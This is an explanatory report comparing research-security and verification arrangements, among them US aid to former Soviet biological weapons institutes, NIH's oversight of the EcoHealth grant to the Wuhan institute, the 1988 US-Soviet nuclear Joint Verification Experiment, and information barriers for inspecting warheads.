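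Between 2017 and 2024 the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, handled 657 allegations of improper foreign influence, 570 of them involving China, according to GAO's *Research Security* (2026). The cases usually ended without a prosecution. Most involved researchers who identified as Asian. GAO found no statistically significant difference between races in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant.

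That is some evidence against bias, because cases opened against Asian researchers on weaker grounds should have led to serious findings less often. But the comparison would miss any bias in how officials decided what was serious, and it leaves out the stress of an investigation that finds no wrongdoing. GAO recommended that all five of the main funding agencies assess whether their safeguards against discrimination work, because none had done so.

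The fear that these cases caused is better documented. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results as *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. The sample was not random, and worried academics may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages could be lower nationally. The survey also took place just as the China Initiative was ending.

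*U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers also fell, from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. American collaboration with the European Union grew by 21 per cent between 2017 and 2024, so a general retreat from foreign partners cannot explain the decline. The pandemic and China's effort to depend less on foreigners may each account for part of it. Simon and Wagner argue that the United States is losing track of leading research, because China now contributes to almost 30 per cent of the world's scientific papers. This argument is strong in fields where Chinese teams are ahead, but weaker where collaboration would reveal more to China than the United States would learn from it.

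Supporters of tighter screening can point to real transfers. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of illegally exporting military technical data. He had given two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. Screening the students might have prevented this, but Roth was an American and had ignored warnings from his university. Clear, enforced rules about who could see the data would have dealt with the problem more directly.

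*The Los Alamos Club* (2022), by the private intelligence company Strider Technologies, identifies at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, and who returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Some later contributed to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, warheads and submarines. Strider sells this kind of research, and its findings do not show how much each person's later work depended on what they learned at Los Alamos. The cases are still troubling, and they show the limits of background checks, because someone who arrives straight from university and joins a weapons programme ten years later has no suspicious history when they are screened.

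The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* reports that Pentagon-funded researchers published about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025. More than 700 involved organisations linked to China's defence industry. The older rules therefore left many such partnerships in place. The figures do not measure what China's military gained, since anyone can read a published paper, although partners may learn things from working together that the paper leaves out.

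Nobody has shown how much harm the screening prevents. Jason Day, a Defense Department official, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) that there was an urgent need to understand the effects of research security policies. In January 2026 the department ordered a damage assessment of selected cases that recent reports had raised. If the assessors can trace particular results or skills into Chinese weapons, that will be better evidence than a count of co-authors.

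## Biological research with former Soviet weapons institutes and a laboratory in Wuhan

Biological research is harder to supervise than most dual-use work because civilian, defensive and weapons projects can use the same staff, strains and equipment. A team studying how a virus causes disease may be looking for a treatment or a better weapon, and much of its work would look the same either way. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), an audit of American aid to former Soviet institutes, cites equipment that can produce either vaccines or weapons.

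International law distinguishes weapons research from peaceful research mainly by purpose. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans producing and stockpiling biological agents for offensive use but permits research on them for peaceful purposes, including vaccines. Keeping a dangerous virus is therefore not in itself a breach, and a visitor who found one would have to learn why the laboratory keeps it. The convention has no provisions for verification.

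The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then used civilian biotechnology as cover for the world's largest biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which was officially a pharmaceutical enterprise. According to its former deputy chief, who later moved to the United States, the whole programme had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. Everything a foreigner saw when visiting a Biopreparat building might have had a plausible medical use.

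Counting materials is also less informative in biology than in nuclear work. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the total with the records, but microbes multiply, so a laboratory can give away a sample and still have a full stock. A dangerous culture can also fit in a vial the size of a thumbnail.

Equipment reveals little about how it is used, as GAO's auditors found when they visited six Russian institutes in December 1999. At Vector, a virology centre in Siberia, they were shown a large chamber for testing how biological agents behave in the air, which is critical to using them as weapons. US Defense Department officials said nobody had used it for years. An institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, had ten smaller chambers in use for toxicology. Both accounts were plausible, but the auditors could not have confirmed either by looking at the chambers.

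### American support for the Soviet institutes

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, and Russia cut the institutes' funding. The annual budget of the microbiology centre at Obolensk, south of Moscow, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Many senior scientists told GAO they earned $40 to $80 a month. An ISTC official estimated that as many as 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists could pose a serious proliferation risk, and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills.

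Between 1994 and 1999 the United States spent about $20 million on research projects with these institutes. It put $8.5 million into 61 projects through the ISTC and $11.7 million into 53 through the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The ISTC projects were mainly on subjects such as new vaccines and environmental clean-up. GAO found in 1999 that only about 37 per cent of the Energy Department programme's money reached the institutes. If that share held for its biological projects, the institutes received about $13 million of the $20 million.

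The money reached more than 2,200 people, including about 745 senior weapons scientists, roughly 15 per cent of the number the ISTC official estimated. Most of the senior scientists GAO met said they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the year on ISTC projects.

American officials then planned a much larger programme, partly because they believed Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to obtain expertise from the institutes. They intended to spend about $220 million between 2000 and 2004. About half was for civilian research, $40 million was for safety and security, and $39 million was for dismantling facilities in Russia, if Russia agreed. Kazakhstan had already agreed to let the United States dismantle a huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, at a cost of $4 million.

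The most sensitive part of the plan was $36 million for research on defences against dangerous pathogens. Several Defense Department officials thought the Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the United States in understanding biological weapons. The Americans therefore expected to learn a great deal from the research, but it would also maintain the Russians' skills in working with such pathogens.

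#### Pledges, visits and resident scientists

Before receiving American money, an institute had to pledge not to do offensive research or help countries of concern or terrorists. Officials at three of the six institutes said that such countries had approached them about questionable dual-use research, and that they had refused because of the pledge. These officials had a strong incentive to tell American auditors this, but the pledge did give directors a practical reason to refuse, since they could lose their grants. State and Defense Department officials said they had classified evidence that the programmes had discouraged such cooperation at 15 or more institutes.

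As elsewhere, the United States reviewed proposals, paid scientists directly and carried out audits. Foreign collaborators typically met the project's manager at least once a year. They could probably tell whether a vaccine project was making progress, but not what the laboratory did between visits.

The Defense Department therefore planned closer supervision of the riskier work. For moderately sensitive projects, a former US military biologist based in Moscow would visit the institutes regularly. For the most sensitive projects, American scientists would live near the institute and work beside the Russians in its laboratory. The department estimated that each resident scientist would cost about $250,000 a year, and that these residencies might eventually take up half its budget for joint research.

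An American scientist living and working at a Russian institute could notice an experiment that was not in the work plan and make sure that the Americans received the same results as the Russians. As of March 2000, Russia had not agreed to this arrangement. The Defense Department said it would not fund the most sensitive projects without an agreement. This was a sensible use of its leverage, because Russia did not yet have the money or the results.

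#### The closed military institutes

The Russian Defence Ministry's biological institutes had stayed out of the ISTC, and the ministry consistently refused to let Americans into them. Russia, the United States and Britain had agreed on an inspection scheme in 1992, which led to visits to some non-military sites, but Russia stopped the visits in 1994. The generals who had directed the Soviet weapons programme now ran the military's much smaller defensive programme.

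The closed institutes made every safeguard at the open ones less effective. GAO concluded that no pledge, review, audit or resident scientist could prevent a Russian researcher from later using skills or results from a joint project in offensive work at a military institute. Russia could also spend the money it saved at the open institutes on the closed ones.

GAO also warned that American money might preserve institutes and specialists that Russia could return to weapons work. Improved buildings and equipment might help that work too. For example, the United States had spent about $500,000 upgrading an animal-breeding facility near Moscow for civilian research, but weapons researchers could in theory have used it. Biopreparat's former deputy chief believed that its leaders tolerated foreign grants because the grants kept the institutes intact when Russia could not pay. Biopreparat had also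 recently dismissed the director of a leading institute that received substantial American funding, which suggested that it still had influence there.

The State, Defense and Energy Departments acknowledged these risks but argued, in a joint reply quoted by Disarmament Diplomacy, that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks". Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was less sure and wanted Congress to examine the programme for unintended consequences.

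The departments had a good case for the civilian projects, because the scientists already had dangerous knowledge and a vaccine project probably added little to it. The case for the defensive research was weaker, because the scientists could learn something new from it about the pathogens most useful in weapons. GAO described the safeguards but did not test how well they worked, so it did not settle the matter.

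#### The openness gained and how it ended

By 2000 the two programmes had given Americans some access to more than 30 of about 50 former Soviet biological weapons institutes. These included 15 of the 20 Russian institutes that the State Department considered most important. The Defense Department told Congress it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not then doing offensive work.

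That confidence was based on more than one inspection. Directors described regular visits from scientists, auditors, members of Congress and companies, and GAO's team was able to talk to staff and take photographs. Hiding a large weapons project from so many people for years would have been difficult, though a small one might have escaped notice. At least 15 non-military institutes had received no ISTC money, and outsiders had much less chance to learn about them.

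The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that Americans in the programmes thought personal relationships with the institutes could do much to prevent proliferation, and had learned that the United States might need to make a long-term commitment.

The work continued for more than a decade. According to figures it gave the National Academies in 2012, the ISTC had funded 702 life-science projects worth $234 million, more than a quarter of its project spending. American agencies acting as partners had put $122 million into 207 projects in Russia. In 2011, a year after Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC, Vector completed three ISTC projects, on smallpox virus, hepatitis C, and influenza in birds and pigs.

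Russia's departure ended this work. The grants' reports, audits and inspection rights ended with the projects or soon afterwards, but the institutes kept the skills and improved buildings that the money had supported. GAO had warned in 2000 of much the same imbalance, in which American access depended on Russian consent but the benefits to the institutes could last.

### The grant to EcoHealth Alliance

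EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded it a grant to study the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats in China. The grant was meant to improve understanding of a public health threat, not to redirect weapons scientists. Some of the work was done at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese government laboratory.

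Judging how NIH supervised this grant does not require settling the disputed origin of COVID-19. The fullest account is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs. The auditors examined whether NIH and EcoHealth had followed the rules, but did not assess the science.

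EcoHealth had spent about $3.4 million of the grant by July 2021. The Wuhan institute's share, a subaward, was $598,611 over five years, or about $120,000 a year. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute under the grant. Federal rules made EcoHealth responsible for supervising the institute and for telling NIH anything it needed to know.

#### The reporting trigger

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In May 2016 officials at NIH's infectious disease institute asked EcoHealth whether its project fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the viruses it proposed to study were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop the experiments and inform NIH if any altered virus grew faster than an agreed limit.

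NIH accepted this in July 2016 and decided that the pause did not apply. In 2018, after a new review system had replaced the pause, NIH added a similar condition to the grant's fifth-year terms. EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded the natural strain's by more than one log (tenfold). The research might then need a special review by HHS.

A trigger of this kind is useful because reviewers cannot always predict an experiment's result. It lets harmless work proceed and reopens the decision if something unexpected happens. But the funder relies on the laboratory to recognise and report such a result. In this case the report also had to pass from Wuhan to EcoHealth in New York before reaching NIH, and NIH had not explained how EcoHealth should report the result or what "immediately" meant.

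Under NIH's procedures, staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether research on dangerous pathogens needed further review, but they did not refer this grant for the special HHS review. The auditors took no position on whether staff should have referred it, though the decision not to made the trigger more important.

EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth began it in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until 3 August 2021, 11 days after NIH asked for it. Under HHS policy, NIH should have followed up within 30 days of the deadline. When NIH read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

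#### EcoHealth's reply

EcoHealth disputed this account in its comments on the audit. It said its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019 but could not submit it, because NIH had just renewed the grant and the system had locked them out. It also said NIH had not answered its questions. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report that month, but found no evidence that it had mentioned trouble with the system or finished uploading the report.

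EcoHealth also said it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no concern. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. If EcoHealth is right, NIH had the result for more than three years before recognising its importance. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notice, but criticised NIH for not defining "immediate notice".

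EcoHealth's third objection was that the virus had not shown enhanced growth. The experiment had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which can come from dead or incomplete viruses as well as infectious ones. EcoHealth also said that the difference in counts appeared only early and disappeared by the end, and that the experiment used too few animals to support a firm conclusion.

This objection may be correct, and the auditors did not rule on it. But the trigger was meant to let NIH make that judgement while it could still stop the work. The wording was also weak, because a limit on "growth" is open to dispute unless the contract specifies which measurement counts.

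#### The request for laboratory notebooks

On 5 November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files supporting the fourth- and fifth-year reports. EcoHealth emailed the institute ten days later, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024). EcoHealth had received no answer by December 2022, when it commented on the audit. An NIH official acknowledged to the auditors that the institute might never provide the records.

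EcoHealth's agreement with the institute gave it the right to examine and audit records of the funded work. EcoHealth met the institute's staff in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. It could have asked for copies of the notebooks during those visits, when the institute was still cooperating. By the time NIH wanted them, EcoHealth had no practical way to enforce its contractual right to the records.

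EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute in April 2020, more than 18 months before asking for the notebooks. It said political tension between the two governments had since shut down communication with the institute's scientists. This convincingly explains why the request failed. The inspector general accepted that the circumstances were difficult but said federal rules still required EcoHealth to ensure access.

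NIH could not obtain the original data from experiments it had paid for, but financial records were much easier to check. The auditors found $89,171 in costs that broke the rules, including a duplicate charge of $2,052 from the Wuhan institute and a $5 alcoholic drink on a six-year-old hotel bill. EcoHealth repaid the full amount, though it disputed some of the findings and noted that the sum was about 1 per cent of its awards.

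#### Suspension and debarment

NIH's first attempt to penalise EcoHealth broke the rules of its parent department, HHS. In April 2020 it ended the grant "for convenience", a reason HHS regulations do not recognise, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH later reversed the decision and suspended the grant instead. HHS eventually debarred EcoHealth, which excluded it from federal grants and contracts.

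| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminates the grant |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant but suspends all work |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH tells EcoHealth that it is ending the Wuhan subaward |
| 17 July 2023 | HHS suspends the Wuhan institute |
| 19 September 2023 | HHS debars the Wuhan institute |
| May 2024 | HHS suspends EcoHealth and its president, Peter Daszak |
| 17 January 2025 | HHS debars EcoHealth and Daszak |

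In August 2022 NIH was willing to continue the rest of the project without Wuhan, on stricter terms that included inspecting every subrecipient's facilities every six months. HHS later sought to debar EcoHealth. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) shows that EcoHealth and Daszak contested the case and proposed a settlement in September 2024. The evidence HHS considered included NIH's analysis of logs from the reporting system that EcoHealth said had locked it out.

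In its notice, HHS (2025) gave the formal ground for acting against EcoHealth as its lack of the "present responsibility" to take part in federal programmes. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) reports that EcoHealth and Daszak were each debarred for five years and that EcoHealth had ended Daszak's employment on 6 January. The committee credited evidence from a House subcommittee's investigation, so its account is partisan, but the debarments are on the official record.

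Debarment can protect future grants, but it could not force the release of the notebooks. The Wuhan institute became ineligible for American money more than three years after NIH had cut off its funds under this grant. EcoHealth depended heavily on government funding and so had more to lose, but it did not have the notebooks.

#### The American order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that replaced much of this case-by-case supervision with a ban. In the order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order ends federal funding for such research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump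 Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), agencies may also end funding for other biological research that could threaten public health or national security.

The order also suspends federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research inside the United States until the government writes a new policy, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reports that violators face loss of federal funding and a five-year debarment, but no criminal penalties.

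China is the only country of concern the order names. But a measure on research data a month earlier had applied the term to seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. If agencies use the same list, the order could also rule out some of the research on dangerous pathogens that the United States once planned with Vector.

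A ban is easier to enforce than a reporting trigger, because an agency can refuse a grant without knowing what happens inside a foreign laboratory. It also ensures that American money does not pay for the research. But a ban is more likely to keep the United States out of dangerous research than to stop it. A laboratory with other funding can carry on, and the United States then has no right to reports, visits or warnings. The subaward was worth about $120,000 a year, probably too little for its loss to stop a major Chinese institute from continuing similar work.

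### Presence, records and remedies compared

The American plan for the Soviet institutes called for someone to be in the laboratory during the most sensitive research. In Wuhan, NIH relied on EcoHealth's visits, calls and annual reports. A resident scientist there could have told NIH about the disputed result within days, allowing NIH to decide whether it counted as enhanced growth. But residents are expensive, and one employed by EcoHealth might have hesitated to report something that could stop EcoHealth's project. A resident who answered to NIH would have been a better safeguard, if China had agreed.

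In both programmes the original records stayed with the institute that did the work. The ISTC could inspect them during a project and for a limited time afterwards, whereas NIH relied on annual reports from EcoHealth and did not seek the original data until the relationship had collapsed. A funder could instead require copies of notebooks and data files with each report before making the next payment. A dishonest laboratory could still keep a second set of notes, but the funder would keep its copies even after a political quarrel.

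The former Soviet institutes also had more reason to cooperate. Their directors told GAO that ISTC grants were crucial to their budgets. The Wuhan institute had less at stake, and NIH gave up what influence it had by renewing EcoHealth's grant in July 2019, two months before the fifth-year report was due, and by stopping the Wuhan institute's money long before asking for its notebooks. Better timing might not have helped, because the Chinese government probably cared far more about controlling the records than about a small American grant.

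The Russian government had also promised the ISTC access, so if an institute turned inspectors away, the other governments could complain to Moscow as well as stop the grant. EcoHealth's right to see records came from a contract with the Wuhan institute, and that contract gave neither EcoHealth nor NIH a claim against the Chinese government.

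## Nuclear laboratories that tested verification methods together

In the programmes described so far, inspection was a condition of research on other subjects. In 1988, American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories jointly researched inspection itself. Each side measured the power of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to find out whether their methods could verify compliance with a treaty that neither country had ratified.

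### The dispute over measuring explosions

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in 1974. It prohibits underground weapons tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the treaty remained unratified, partly because some American senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

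The United States used seismic stations outside the Soviet Union to estimate the yields of Soviet underground tests. Scientists convert the size of the seismic waves into a yield using a formula based on past explosions of known size. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. An identical explosion at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan would produce a stronger signal, so the formula would overestimate its yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of a 1965 American test in Alaska, which had an announced yield of 80 kilotons but an estimated yield of 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula.

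American analysts corrected for this, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they made the correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested. This made a legal test near the limit more likely to look illegal. Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons after the best available correction, but only by amounts that normal measurement error could explain.

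Officials described the seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, but a government planning to cheat could not count on such an error. A 300-kiloton test had a one-in-40 chance of registering at 150 or less, and the same chance of registering at 600 or more. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) points out that two such tests had a one-in-1,600 chance of both appearing legal.

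Scientists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If each method is uncertain by a factor K and the errors are independent, combining n methods gives an uncertainty factor of K raised to the power 1/√n. For example, three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Knowing the true yields of a few past explosions at a site would help further, because scientists would no longer have to guess how its rock affects the waves.

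President Ronald Reagan instead wanted to use CORRTEX, a method developed at Los Alamos. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a satellite hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed end, so engineers can use their travel time to calculate how much cable is left and how fast the shock is moving. In the same rock, a faster shock indicates a larger explosion.

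The Reagan administration called CORRTEX a direct measurement, but like seismic methods, it infers the yield from the movement of rock. The estimate depends on knowing the properties of the rock and the exact position of the cable. For a test near the yield limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

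CORRTEX also works only if the testing country announces the explosion and lets foreigners put a cable beside it, so it cannot find secret tests, which inspectors would have to do under a complete ban. A former Pentagon official quoted by van der Vink and Paine wrote that opponents of a complete ban saw this as an advantage, because time spent discussing CORRTEX would delay a ban. Van der Vink and Paine favoured further limits on testing and wrote about the administration's motives as critics, but their evidence for this motive came from an official who had recently left the administration.

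### What each side installed and measured

In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both test sites to compare the rival methods. Twenty experts from each country visited the other's site in January 1988. At the end of May the two governments signed the Joint Verification Experiment agreement, which was 105 pages long with its annex.

Each side could put sensing cables in the hole containing the bomb and in a satellite hole beside it, and could use recordings from designated seismic stations far from the explosion. In June each side gave the other yields, geological information and seismic records for five earlier tests, which allowed both to improve their formulas whatever happened in the experiment.

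The satellite hole in Kazakhstan nearly stopped the project because it had to run parallel to the main hole for hundreds of metres, and Soviet engineers said they could not drill one straight enough. The Americans doubted this until they inspected a Soviet attempt. Troy Wade, then a senior Energy Department official, recalls in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007) that he expected the Soviets to refuse when the United States offered to drill the hole. They agreed, and American military transport aircraft carried a drilling rig and crew into the central Soviet Union. Wade remembered five aircraft and a cost of about $12 million, while Lamb cites testimony that there were seven aircraft.

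The scientists then had to agree on how the rock at each site would behave. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American participants, describes how both teams tested rock samples and built models of the shock wave. They had feared that their models would disagree, but their first laboratory results matched closely when they compared them in Nevada in July.

The Soviet Union had proposed that each country explode its own bomb at the other's site. The visitors would have known the bomb's approximate yield from its design and could have judged both methods against that figure. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home. For the experiment, the two sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, which meant judging one shock-wave measurement by another.

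The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. American participants recalled that the American and Soviet cable data agreed well. However, according to press reports, the American cable data gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while seismic data gave about 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the method the United States preferred had registered an American "violation".

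The State Department said that the test had complied with the treaty. It may well have, and the treaty allows for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. But Lamb calculated that if the yield was 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as accurate as the department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The American and Soviet cable readings agreed well, but both could have been wrong in the same direction. The Energy Department reportedly decided to estimate the yield again from the radioactive debris.

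The Soviet explosion, Shagan, followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The participants again reported good agreement between the two sides. In a statement that day, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" and should lead the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments showed that foreign scientists could install the equipment and take readings without wrecking a test, but they were weaker evidence that CORRTEX was more accurate than the seismic method it was meant to replace.

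### What stayed hidden

A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that a cable can pick up. Detailed recordings of the pulse would reveal secrets about the bomb's design and performance, so both sides had reason to limit what the visitors' instruments could record. The Americans had designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid capturing this information. Visitors could examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, because its size and shape affect the shock wave, but they could not look inside.

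The Soviet delegation's technical leader, Viktor Mikhailov, brought two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details of the bomb's performance. The agreement did not allow the delegation to use them. Don Eilers of Los Alamos thought Mikhailov had brought them to show off Soviet technology. He may have been right, but the oscilloscopes would also have been useful for spying, and the hosts could judge them only by what they were capable of recording.

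After the experiment, engineers from both countries spent many months designing "anti-intrusiveness" devices to block everything on the cable except the signal needed to measure the yield. Under the treaty's 1990 protocol, the testing country supplies each device from designs that both sides have approved, and the visitors install it while the hosts watch. Either side may test the device, but may touch it only while the other side watches. Once everybody has left the area before the explosion, the testing country alone controls when the device cuts off the signal. The visitors must therefore trust the host at the moment of the explosion, although cutting the signal too early would leave an obvious gap in their data.

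The governments also kept results from the public. The Soviet government allowed the US government to publish the yields of the Soviet tests, but according to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused. Outside scientists therefore could not use the new data to check whether the accusations of cheating were justified.

### What the experiment did for the treaties

The Senate unanimously approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions on 25 September 1990, and both came into force that December. Under the new protocol, either country could use cables to measure the yield of any test the other planned above 50 kilotons. It could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons.

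Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, an account from an archive of US-Russian laboratory cooperation, credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The experiment removed the objection that the Reagan administration had raised most often. The treaties probably did not need it on technical grounds, given what calibrated seismic stations could do. By 1990 the treaties limited little that either military still wanted, because both countries had been free to test larger warheads until 1976 and more accurate missiles had since made high yields less important.

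The United States never used the method on a Soviet test under the treaty, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty took effect. Soviet scientists did measure American tests under the new rules, including one called Junction in 1992.

Many participants thought the personal contacts had mattered more than the measurements. Mikhailov, who said he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, told Eilers that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to those cities. The contacts also had practical results, though participants may overstate their value. Mikhailov took an American delegation to Arzamas-16 in October 1990 and later supported joint work as Russia's atomic energy minister. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first research contracts in October 1992. According to Los Alamos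 Science, a joint programme that started in 1994 to protect and account for nuclear material grew from $2 million to $45 million in about two years.

### Information barriers

The next problem was how to inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads. An inspector could identify it from the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off, but the same readings could reveal its exact composition and mass, which are secret. American and Russian laboratories tried to protect this information with an information barrier, a device or procedure that shows an inspector an agreed answer and hides the secret data.

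Much of this work took place under the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1996. In August 2000 scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors, using a plutonium weapon component in a closed container. A computer in a shielded enclosure compared detector readings with agreed limits, for example checking whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. The visitors saw only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. In 2009 the Russian laboratory at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, demonstrated its own system to American visitors.

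Because the equipment hides so much, a green light gives the inspector little information. If the agreed test is for at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, a container with 2.1 kilograms and one with four would both pass, and so would a plain lump of plutonium that had never been in a warhead. Engineers can make the test more specific by comparing the object with a stored "template" of a known warhead, again displaying only whether they match. But the inspector then needs some reason to believe that the warhead used to make the template was real.

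#### Trusting a device that either side could alter

The host worries that the inspector has hidden a recorder or transmitter in the device to carry away secrets, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green no matter what is in the container. Neither can rule out tampering by looking at the readings, because the device is designed to hide them. Anyone checking claims about AI work on secret systems would have much the same difficulty.

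Negotiators had faced this problem in the 1970s, when planning how to verify peaceful nuclear explosions. Under the arrangement Wade describes, the visitors had to send two complete sets of measuring equipment. The host could take both sets apart to inspect them, then choose which one the visitors would use. This protected the host well, but the visitors would have needed to watch closely or retest the equipment afterwards. The two countries spent a great deal on the procedures and equipment but never used them for a peaceful explosion.

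A similar method can protect the inspector. The host builds several identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle. In a hypothetical example, the host builds ten devices, and the inspector dismantles one and can always detect tampering in it. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives a 28 per cent chance that the inspector measures with a rigged device and dismantles an unaltered one. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best strategy is to rig two, and the chance of cheating undetected falls to 13 per cent.

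The inspector can never take home the device that made the measurement, because it may still contain secret data. Instead, the inspector can test it beforehand on unclassified material with known properties, to check that it shows green and red lights when it should. That would expose a device that always shows green, but perhaps not one that the host can switch with a hidden signal.

Joint design, seals, shared custody and simple electronics make tampering harder. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built a prototype around a type of processor from the 1970s. They reasoned that nobody making chips then would have planned to subvert a future warhead inspection, and that the chip's parts are large enough to examine under a microscope. This approach guards against tampering with the processor better than with the components connected to it.

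None of the American and Russian devices became part of a working inspection system. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without any routine inspections. The demonstrations showed that a host could let foreigners measure a secret object without revealing the readings, but not whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attempt to cheat.

### The American exchange with China's weapons laboratories

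Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began a similar exchange with Chinese laboratories in 1994. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. The scientists discussed how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, control nuclear exports, monitor sites remotely, and protect and account for nuclear material. Officials from several American agencies reviewed the activities in advance, and the discussions were unclassified.

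The most practical result was a demonstration in the summer of 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. American and Chinese specialists installed equipment to control access to nuclear material and to monitor and measure it. A government can use such a system to detect theft without giving foreigners access to its weapons. The United States also benefited if Chinese material was less likely to reach a third country or a terrorist group, so the two sides' interests conflicted less than they would have over inspecting each other's warheads.

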